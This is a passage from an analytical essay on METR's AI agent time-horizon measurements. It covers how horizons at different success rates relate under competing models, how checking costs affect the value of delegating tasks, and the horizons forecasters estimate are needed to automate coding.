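The two models' predictions also differ for long tasks, this time in the other direction. On a task ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon, the logistic curve predicts a 12 percent chance of success and the half-life model predicts 0.1 percent. The difference matters if failed attempts are cheap and easy to spot, because an agent that succeeds once in eight tries may still be useful.

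### The ratios METR has measured

Under the half-life model, every agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR's estimates for three Anthropic models all give higher ratios. The last column shows the 99% horizon that METR's curve would imply for each model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 38 seconds |
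| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 5.2 | about 4 minutes |

Ord had only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure to compare with his prediction and considered it close enough given the noise. The range of 4 to 6 that Kwa and colleagues later reported is harder to reconcile with a half-life, because the whole range is above the predicted 3.1.

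The Opus 4.5 row shows that an implied 99% horizon can be unreliable. Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a 50% horizon about five times as long, yet the formula gives it a 99% horizon less than a fifth as long. It is hard to believe that the newer model was less reliable on half-minute tasks, and noise in the slope is a more likely explanation. At the lower end of METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon, 1 hour 49 minutes, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon would be a typical 4 to 1.

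Averaged over many models, the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons has been fairly stable. Kwa and colleagues found that the two grew at nearly the same rate, with 50% horizons doubling every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days. A forecaster can reasonably divide a 50% horizon by about five to estimate the 80% horizon, as long as the figure comes from the trend and not from one model. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but has not measured them.

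### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a number k to the half-life model:

horizon at p = T50 × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. The estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, because adding a parameter always improves the fit, but k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. As AI models improved, k hardly changed, and almost all of the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task.

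If k is 0.6, a 50% horizon of one month gives an 80% horizon of 25 hours and a 99% horizon of 9 minutes. A 99% horizon of one month would need a 50% horizon of about 97 work-years. For tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 6%, compared with 0.1% in the half-life model.

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. In his comparison, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The gap depends on the curves' slopes and is smaller in the one-month example, where the Weibull gives 9 minutes and the logistic gives 48. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

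The apparent fall in the hazard may not be real. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and that the hazard never changes within any task. The agent succeeds on 72 percent of one-hour tasks, so the first hour appears to carry a 28 percent risk. Its success rate on 11-hour tasks is only about 7 percent lower, relative to its rate on 10-hour tasks, so the eleventh hour appears to carry about a quarter of the first hour's risk. This is because almost all of the agent's successes at those lengths are on the easier tasks. Pooling the two kinds also gives a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, a ratio of about 4 to 1. That is close to what METR measures, even though each kind on its own has a ratio of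 3.1.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not show whether hazards are constant or rising within tasks, because the curve gives one average for each task length and does not separate changes within a task from differences between tasks.

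Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent faces the same total risk in two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both one-hour attempts succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls within a task, the second hour of the long task is safer than a fresh first hour, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should be lower than the success rate on the long task. If the hazard rises, it should be higher.

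Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. In his main analyses, no model had a 95% interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, comparisons between runs launched at different times clearly indicated a rising hazard. The evidence was weaker in the enlarged 2026 data, where the same comparison was possible for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the rise was no longer clear for any of the ten.

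The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks have harder steps as well as more steps, the results could look the same even if the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Zhao thinks only experiments that use the same task at several lengths can separate these explanations.

This dispute leaves the conversion between horizons about as uncertain as Ord described it. A horizon describes average success across tasks, and both the logistic and the Weibull curve still describe that average, whatever causes it. But the data no longer support the inference that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. An agent that has completed three weeks of a month-long project may be no more likely to get through the next day without failing than it was at the start.

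### Harder tasks and unlucky attempts

GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length, which is typical of METR's data. Fithian calculates that if the chance of success depended only on a task's length, agents would get the same result every time on about 60 percent of the tasks they attempted repeatedly. The actual figure was 83 percent.

Results are similar for four attempts at the same task. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding on all four attempts is only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the agent would need an 84 percent success rate on each attempt, and on METR's curve that length would be about seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. Getting from 80 to 99 percent therefore depends largely on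 learning to do the particular tasks that the agent now fails every time, and only partly on making fewer random mistakes.

The spread in difficulty also makes "80% horizon" ambiguous. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) distinguished two meanings. The "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, while the "marginal" one uses a randomly chosen task of that length. The two agree at 50 percent, where unusually easy and unusually hard tasks cancel out. At 80 percent, easy tasks can raise the success rate by at most 20 points while hard ones can lower it by up to 80, so the marginal horizon is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

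Moss first took METR's figures to be typical horizons, which would have made them about ten times too long as a guide to how an agent does on a random task. A METR researcher replied that the logistic fit includes every run at a given length, on hard and easy tasks alike, so the figures are closer to marginal horizons. Moss accepted that his description had been wrong, but doubted that METR's figures were true marginal horizons either.

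A statistician who works with METR also computed marginal 80% horizons and got results about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks with no usable human timing, for which METR estimates how long people would take. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. When METR underestimates how long a task takes, the task can look surprisingly hard for its length. Moss's model treats this as a real difference in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. The statistician's approach relies on tasks with measured times and seems better suited to the question, but it leaves few long tasks. By his count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

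### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The number is probably this high because failures would be rare. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time would be expected to fail only three of 300 tasks, and would have about a 5 percent chance of failing none. With 30 tasks, it would pass them all about three times in four, and its results would then look the same as those of an agent that never fails. If each band covered a fourfold range, METR would need eight or nine bands to get from one second to 30 hours, or about 2,500 tasks, more than ten times the 228 in its suite.

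The tasks would also have to vary enough to include whatever would make the agent fail in real use. An agent that had only mastered debugging could look 99 percent reliable if it were tested on three hundred versions of the same debugging exercise.

Errors in the tasks also make the 99% horizon hard to measure. METR says that the share of tasks with unfair instructions or faulty scoring would have to be well below 1 percent. If 2 percent of tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98 percent at every task length, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The same benchmark could still give a good estimate of the 50% horizon, because a two-point error in the success rate barely moves the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

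Current agents reach 99 percent success only on very short tasks, if at all, and METR finds it harder to design such tasks and get reliable human times for them. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a recorded time of six minutes may include only two or three minutes of actual work.

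Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks makes this worse. If an agent succeeds about 99 percent of the time throughout that range, a change of a fraction of a percentage point could move its 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other. METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is within that range.

Even the 80% horizon is partly an extrapolation. Failures on very easy tasks can flatten METR's curve and lower that figure, but so can progress on hard tasks. The curve has only two parameters for each agent, so an agent that gets better at tasks it completes only 20 percent of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even though it does no worse on any task. METR's researcher recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough data. METR did not use one because the 80% figure began as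 a robustness check, the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and METR repeats the fit about 300,000 times to produce its results.

### How often people succeed

A requirement of 80 or 99 percent is easier to judge when compared with the human success rate on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and 286 (51 percent) succeeded. According to the paper's appendix, all 286 successes came from the roughly 460 attempts on the largest set of tasks, which would make the success rate on that set 62 percent. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

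Kwa and colleagues put the human 50% horizon at about 1.5 hours, somewhat above the AI Futures Project's figure of one hour. They had expected something near eight hours, because that was the most time METR paid people to spend on a task. They consider 1.5 hours artificially low. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or interruptions. The bonuses also encouraged quitting, because someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to an easier task. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, the pass mark was the average human score, so many people were bound to fail.

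Human success also falls more slowly with task length than a half-life would predict. Ord noted that people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then give 6 percent at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20 percent. People may be better than agents at noticing and fixing their mistakes, but Ord also suggested that the chart could be mixing people of different ability. The stronger ones would then account for most of the successes on long tasks, just as easy tasks do in the mixture described above. His 2026 post gives people a k of about 0.37, well below the 0.6 for AI agents, though mixed ability could also affect that figure.

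On tasks lasting 30 seconds or less, METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95 percent, even after METR had removed the tasks that more than one person failed. People got only one try at the multiple-choice questions, so a slip of attention counted as a failure. With a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the Weibull formula gives people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. Yet professionals can reliably do ten minutes of work. At work they can check their answers, ask a colleague, or come back to a problem the next morning, and METR's experiments gave them little reason to do any of this.

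A threshold that compares AI with experts, as Ngo's does, would use the human success rate instead of a fixed 50, 80 or 99 percent. METR's figure of about half is probably too low for this purpose, because it comes from contractors who could earn more by giving up. A better estimate would require people with a reason to finish.

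## What success rate delegated work requires

The right success rate for a horizon threshold depends on the kind of work a forecaster has in mind. An agent that fails half the time can still save money if its failures cost little to find and fix, while one that fails once in fifty attempts can lose money if that failure goes unnoticed and does enough damage.

### The cost of delegating a task

Let one unit be the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose that an attempt by the agent costs 0.05 units, that checking the result costs 0.2, and that the person redoes the whole task whenever the check finds a failure. If the check finds every failure and the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating costs on average

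0.05 + 0.2 + (1 − p)

Delegation is worthwhile when its cost is below 1 unit, which requires a success rate p above 25 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time cuts the cost by a quarter, to 0.75 units.

Real checks miss some failures. If the check misses a share m of them, and each missed failure later costs L units, the average cost of a failure rises from 1 to (1 − m) + mL. Delegation then pays only when

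p > 1 − 0.75 / ((1 − m) + mL)

The table gives the lowest success rate at which delegation is worthwhile. The last row does not include the 0.2 units for the check, because nobody checks in that case.

| Share of failures the check misses | Each miss costs 20 units | Each miss costs 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 1% | 37% | 85% |
| 10% | 74% | 98% |
| 50% | 93% | 99.6% |
| No check | 95% | 99.8% |

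For a task that takes a day, 20 units is about a month of work and 400 units is more than a year and a half. METR says some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. The table suggests that both conditions have to hold. Even if a failure could do 400 units of damage, the agent needs only a 25 percent success rate when the check always catches the failure. Better checking can help as much as a better agent. If a company reduces the share of failures it misses from 10 percent to 1 percent, it can use an agent that fails eight times as often.

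The same agent can meet these required success rates at very different task lengths. Under METR's logistic curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of one work-month would succeed on 25% of tasks that take about three and a half months, 74% of tasks that take about 49 hours, and 98% of tasks that take under two hours.

The calculation assumes that a person always redoes failed work from scratch, which may not be true. If repairing a failed attempt took half as long as starting again, delegation with a perfect check would be worthwhile at any success rate, since even an agent that never succeeded would leave a total cost of 0.75 units. But METR expects that an agent with twice the horizon, even if it needs half as many interventions, will probably fail in more complex ways that take a person longer to fix.

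The second assumption is that the person's own work is flawless. Suppose that one in 100 tasks done by a person also contains a hidden error costing 400 units. Doing the task by hand then costs 5 units on average, and the success rate the agent needs in the 400-unit case falls from 98 percent to about 89 percent. The required success rate therefore depends on how often people make the same mistakes.

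### What checks cost in practice

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation in *GDPval* for an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks they analysed, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version of it, so a review took 27 percent as long as the task. They counted an attempt as a success only if an expert preferred it to a human professional's version, and assumed that the user would otherwise do the task by hand.

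On this basis, GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the comparisons, would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. The smaller o4-mini won 29.1 percent and would have roughly broken even, at 1.02 times. GPT-5 won 39 percent and would have reached 1.12 times. The break-even win rate is about 28 percent, close to the 25 percent above, because in both cases reviewing takes up nearly all of the time spent on delegating.

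The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is just under 2 percent of all attempts. GPT-5 saves about 11 percent of the expert's time. If reviewers missed one catastrophe in ten, that saving would disappear once each missed catastrophe cost more than about 60 times as much as the task, the equivalent of 400 hours of work. Mistakes that expensive would be rare in retail but may not be in medicine or law. But the most common rating for a failure was "acceptable but subpar", so many of the failures would not need a full day's work to put right.

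Reviewing also limits how much a better agent can speed up work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if an expert reviews every output, even an AI system that never failed could make the GDPval tasks only 3.6 times faster. A larger speedup requires the expert to check less. In the cost model above, where a check misses a tenth of failures, checking stops being worthwhile once the agent's failure rate falls below about 1.2 percent if a failure costs 20 units, or below 0.06 percent if it costs 400. This is a second reason to care about success rates near 100 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time can already speed up a person who checks its work, but the person can stop checking only if the agent is nearly perfect.

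But people may stop checking too early. Lijo models a worker who believes that an AI system makes a tenth as many errors as it really does. With plausible numbers, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after someone deals with the extra mistakes. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer checking short briefs with figures from company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is weak evidence about people, but it suggests that the share of missed failures may rise as people trust agents more.

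### When the automatic check is too lenient

For software, the easiest check is to run automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how much such tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent solves a problem if its code change passes the project's tests. METR asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 changes by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

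The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR treated that figure as the best achievable score, so a model with a 34 percent approval rate would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

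Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. This difference affects the success rate that the cost model requires. An agent might pass the tests on 60 percent of problems but produce acceptable changes on only 30 percent. It then fails on 70 percent of problems, and the tests miss 43 percent of those failures (30 of the 70 percentage points). If a missed failure costs 20 units, the required success rate is 92 percent. If the failure is only untidy code, and cleaning it up later costs twice as much as the original task, the required rate is 48 percent.

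METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the agents to meet.

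Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that reject valid solutions because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. In METR's sample, the maintainers found such tests on only one of 27 problems where they looked at changes that had failed the tests.

These reviewers gave a score of 68 percent to human professional work that had already gone into use, far short of a 98 percent threshold. A required success rate near 100 percent therefore makes sense only if the judge would also give competent people a high score.

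### Retries and repeated failures

If one attempt costs little, a user can make several. Four independent attempts at 50 percent success produce at least one good result 94 percent of the time, because all four fail only one time in sixteen. The user still needs a check that can identify a good result. With the costs above and a perfect check, trying up to four times before giving up costs 0.53 units on average, compared with 0.75 for a single attempt.

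If the agent instead succeeds every time on half of the tasks and fails every time on the rest, retries don't raise the success rate. Each task in the failing half costs one unit for four attempts and four checks, plus another unit for the person to do the work. Averaged over all tasks, delegation costs 1.13 units, so the user would be better off never delegating.

METR's data are closer to this second case. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, four attempts would complete about 65% of the tasks, far below 94%.

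On those numbers, even a second attempt isn't worthwhile. After one failure, the task is twice as likely to come from the third that GPT-5 always fails as from the mixed third, so a second attempt would succeed only about one time in six. That is below the 25 percent needed to justify an attempt and a check. Switching to another model may also help less than hoped, because Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete.

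Estimates that treat retries as independent are too favourable for the same reason. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GPT-5's speed-up on GDPval would rise from 1.12 to 1.39 if the expert kept trying until one attempt was good enough. They apply GPT-5's average win rate to every attempt, as if a task it had just failed were no harder than any other. But they also point out two advantages for the agent: a professional who sees a bad result can change the instructions, and the next review will probably go faster. A retry with useful feedback differs from METR's repeated runs, which simply repeat the task.

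One advantage of consistent failure is that a user may learn to recognize it. A user who could tell in advance which half of the tasks the agent would fail could delegate only the other half, at an average cost of 0.63 units, with no retries.

### Chains of steps

Steps need a higher success rate when each one depends on the output of the last. If ten dependent steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, all ten succeed only 11 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, all ten succeed 90 percent of the time. This is the main reason to think that long projects need near-perfect agents.

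The usual reply is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of its tries at a step, so that without repairs it completes a chain of ten steps 11 percent of the time. Now suppose it detects 90 percent of its failures and repeats each failed step until it finds nothing wrong. Of every 100 tries at a step, 80 succeed, 18 fail and lead to another try, and 2 fail unnoticed. A step then ends well 80 times out of 82, or 97.6 percent of the time, and the chain of ten succeeds 78 percent of the time, even though the agent is no more likely to succeed on any single try.

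The errors the agent doesn't catch still add up over long chains. With 100 steps, the same agent succeeds 8 percent of the time, and to reach 50 percent it would have to miss fewer than 3 percent of its failures. The calculation also assumes that each retry of a step is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which METR's data on repeated runs make doubtful for the hardest steps.

Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, released a year later, did so in 2 of 32. The most common cause of failure for o1 was giving up too early, which accounted for 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks because it could do the easier ones, so the comparison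 is better evidence of a change in how agents fail than of how reliable they are.

People can also keep failures from compounding by checking each step. If a person checks all ten steps perfectly and redoes the failures, an agent with 80 percent success per step cuts the project's cost to 45 percent of the cost by hand. If the person checks only at the end and starts again if any step failed, the cost rises to 114 percent. A project of a month or a year therefore needs a much lower success rate if someone can judge its parts as they are finished.

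### Large tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that horizons have become extremely long on software tasks that require no new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to verify, which lets agents check their own work. As of March 2026, he tentatively put the 50% horizon on these tasks between a month and several years, provided that agents could spend about as much as a person would cost. He expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon would be "more like hours or days than months".

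He attributes the long 50% horizon to the agents' ability to write tests and then work against them for as long as necessary. Poor decisions usually show up as failed tests, so the agent can keep correcting them. On most other work, agents have trouble noticing their mistakes.

Greenblatt used scaffolding he had written himself to give agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 work-years. He estimated that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. In one project, the result beat or nearly beat a large proprietary program in some respects but fell short of it in others, and it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. He also spent an hour or two writing guidance, and had to remind the agents to continue when they stopped before the work was done. On a research task that depended on finding good ideas, they made between a few days'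 and just over a week's worth of progress.

He did not reveal what the projects were, so nobody else can check these estimates. Better public evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI. Agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests the agent has not seen. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presents the early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

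Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. At about $54 an hour, the average wage implied by the GDPval figures, the attempt cost 0.7 to 6 percent as much as the engineer's work would have. Checking the result cost almost nothing, so even a one in ten chance of success would have justified the attempt.

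MirrorCode also shows how unusual these conditions are. The original program defines exactly what the new one should do, and new software rarely has such a reference. Models may also have seen the original code in training, although Epoch AI reports successes on programs that showed no sign of memorization and failures on some that did. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the best model scored 56 percent and every model failed on the most complex programs. One run cost $2,600. At that price, four failed attempts would cost more than a month of human work at the same wage, so the cost of retries would no longer be negligible.

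If Greenblatt is right, the choice of success rate for a threshold matters even more on these tasks than on METR's. If the 50% horizon were one work-year and the 90% horizon were three working days, the ratio would be more than 80 to 1, compared with about 13 to 1 on METR's logistic curve. He attributes most failures at a given task length to differences between tasks rather than bad luck on a particular run, which fits the pattern in METR's repeated attempts. The agent would then be able to complete some year-long projects but would fail every time at some jobs that take a few days. It could be very valuable to someone who chooses its projects carefully, but frustrating to someone who has to delegate whatever comes up.

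### Is 50 percent enough?

In May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview led some commentators to worry that the model had "broken" the horizon chart. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50 percent. He argued that models still had plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks at 80 percent, and more at 95 percent. He considers reliability the central problem of generative AI, and a chart that measures only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance". He added that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody knows whether the trend holds there.

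In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for his view. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and introduced faults in the agents' tools. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but their overall measure of reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks.

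Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and some did worse when the request was reworded. They handled broken tools well. Their stated confidence had become more accurate on average, but on the assistant tasks it distinguished successes from failures no better than before, and users need that distinction to decide which results to check. Serious rule violations were rare in the customer service tasks, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

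These results are compatible with the steady rise in METR's 80% horizons because Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from average success. An agent can complete many more tasks while remaining just as erratic on those it completes only sometimes. Their agents seem to have varied more from run to run than METR's, which would make retries more useful on their tasks and unattended use riskier. With two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, it is hard to know which pattern is more typical.

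One recommendation is to set the required reliability by how independently the agent works. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person approves its work before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds with nobody watching. One reader of Marcus's post made a similar distinction, calling 50 percent "genuinely transformative" for someone who reviews the output and a disaster for a company that sends it straight to customers. He thought the second use would require a success rate somewhere between 95 and 99.9 percent.

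Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence that anyone can leave an agent unsupervised. But calling 50% a low bar assumes that failures do serious damage or are hard to find. Where people can check the work easily and accurately, an agent could change how they work long before it succeeded half the time. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that AI able to do month-long tasks even half the time would transform society. That possibility is most plausible for work that is easy to check, and least plausible where mistakes surface only after months. A forecast for the whole economy also has to account for bottleneck tasks that delay other work.

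For that second kind of work, it would be hard to prove that an agent met the bar even if it did. Lijo gives an example in which checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85 percent of outputs contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, a company would have to examine 352 outputs and find no errors. If each output were a month-long project that took a fifth of a month to examine, the checks would take nearly six work-years.

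## The horizon needed to automate coding

Forecasters have been more specific about coding than about any other kind of work. The AI 2027 forecasters published the horizon and success rate they thought full automation of coding would require, and explained their reasons. Some have since changed their numbers.

### The superhuman coder and the automated coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives the full definition of a superhuman coder. A company has one when 5 percent of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to work in any of the researchers' specialities. Coding here includes implementing an experiment but not deciding which experiments to run. A company with 200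 research engineers could run 6,000 agents, each finishing in a day, on average, what takes the best engineer six working weeks.

The speed condition is the harder one to meet by adding agents, because 30 times as many workers don't finish a project 30 times as fast. In a December 2025 correction, Lifland and Jurkovic assume that a speedup is worth its square in extra workers, so agents that are 30 times as fast are worth 900 times as many agents at normal speed. With 30 times as many agents as engineers, a superhuman coder would therefore supply 27,000 times as much labour as AI that matched the engineers one for one at their own speed.

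In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved to an easier milestone, the automated coder, which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it by comparing two versions of a present-day AI company. One keeps its programmers and uses no AI for coding. The other has no programmers and devotes 5 percent of its computing power to the AI. If the second company progresses as fast as the first, the AI is an automated coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

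A company that reached this point might still want to keep its programmers, since people and AI together could do more than either alone. Under the 5 percent limit, an AI with all the necessary skills doesn't count until it is cheap enough to run. But the AI only has to match the existing staff and doesn't have to meet the two thirtyfold conditions.

It is uncertain how much harder those conditions make the milestone. In METR's data, agents worked about five times as fast as people and cost, on average, perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore first added only four months of progress for cost and speed, with an 80 percent interval from two weeks to two and a half years. For AI that starts at human cost and speed, Lifland estimated 6.9 months. The December correction shows that better reasoning would have given 0.7 years on one set of data and 1.9 years on another.

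Lifland and Jurkovic handled cost and speed separately from the horizon. Their horizon requirement is for AI that works as well as all of a company's programmers combined, which is close to the ability the automated coder needs. That makes it reasonable to compare the horizons they chose in April 2025 with later ones, even though the milestone's name changed.

### Why six months became ten years

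Both forecasters estimated the horizon required at an 80% success rate. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 work-months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two work-years. Lifland's median was ten work-years, about 80 times as long, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

The people in METR's experiments had a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic thought AI might already outperform people at many coding tasks at that horizon. He took ten years as a sensible upper limit on the horizon needed to automate coding, but expected that AI with a one-month horizon on METR's measure could automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

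This argument has two weaknesses. AI could automate large parts of the work with some help without being able to replace every programmer. The 90-minute figure also probably understates what people can do, because METR's testers had reasons to give up early.

Lifland first estimated the horizon an AI would need on real work, rather than on METR's tasks, to automate coding. He measured each task by how long it would take the best human engineers with strong incentives. His estimate was six months, with an 80 percent interval from one week to 12 years. He thought an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, while a horizon under a week seemed very unlikely to be enough.

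He then converted this into a horizon on METR's scale, so that he could compare it with METR's trend. He had several reasons to make it longer:

- METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work. He guessed that the most important is poor feedback, where nothing tells the programmer whether the work is going well.
- METR's testers were fairly competent, but they weren't the best engineers and weren't always experts in the task.
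- The testers didn't know the code in advance, so they took longer than a company's own staff would.

The last two points make METR's horizons look long, because an agent gets credit for the testers' time. But some of METR's scoring rules are stricter than a real employer's would be, so its tasks may be harder in that respect than the work they represent.

Weighing these by judgement, Lifland raised the median from six months on real work to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. He also widened the interval from a factor of about 25 either side of the median to a factor of 120, which puts its upper end at 1,200 years. He admitted that this sounds high but thought it possible that METR's tasks differ enormously from real ones, or that its testers are enormously slower than the engineers an AI would have to replace.

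The upper part of this range can't be a literal length of one person's work, because nobody works on one task for much more than 40 years, let alone 1,200. It is better understood as a point on METR's trend line at which Lifland expects AI to have become good enough at six-month projects in a real company. Taking his ten-year figure literally would greatly overstate what he requires of AI.

### Checking the factor of 20 against METR's data

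METR's results offer a rough check on this conversion, though Lifland didn't derive his number this way. Each additional messiness feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If real coding projects have three more of these features than METR's tasks do, an agent that succeeds on 80% of METR's tasks of a given length would succeed on about 56% of real tasks of that length. To get back to 80%, the agent would need a horizon nearly four times as long, assuming METR's logistic curve and the typical fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons. With six extra features, its success rate would fall to 32% and it would need a horizon 12 times as long.

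The second factor is the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers. The table multiplies the two factors and applies the result to Lifland's six months.

| Extra messiness features | No contractor gap | Contractors 5 times slower | Contractors 18 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 9 years | 34 years |
| 6 | 6 years | 30 years | 108 years |

Lifland's ten-year horizon is close to the result for three extra features and the smallest contractor gap that METR observed. But the evidence is also compatible with a horizon of two years or of more than a century.

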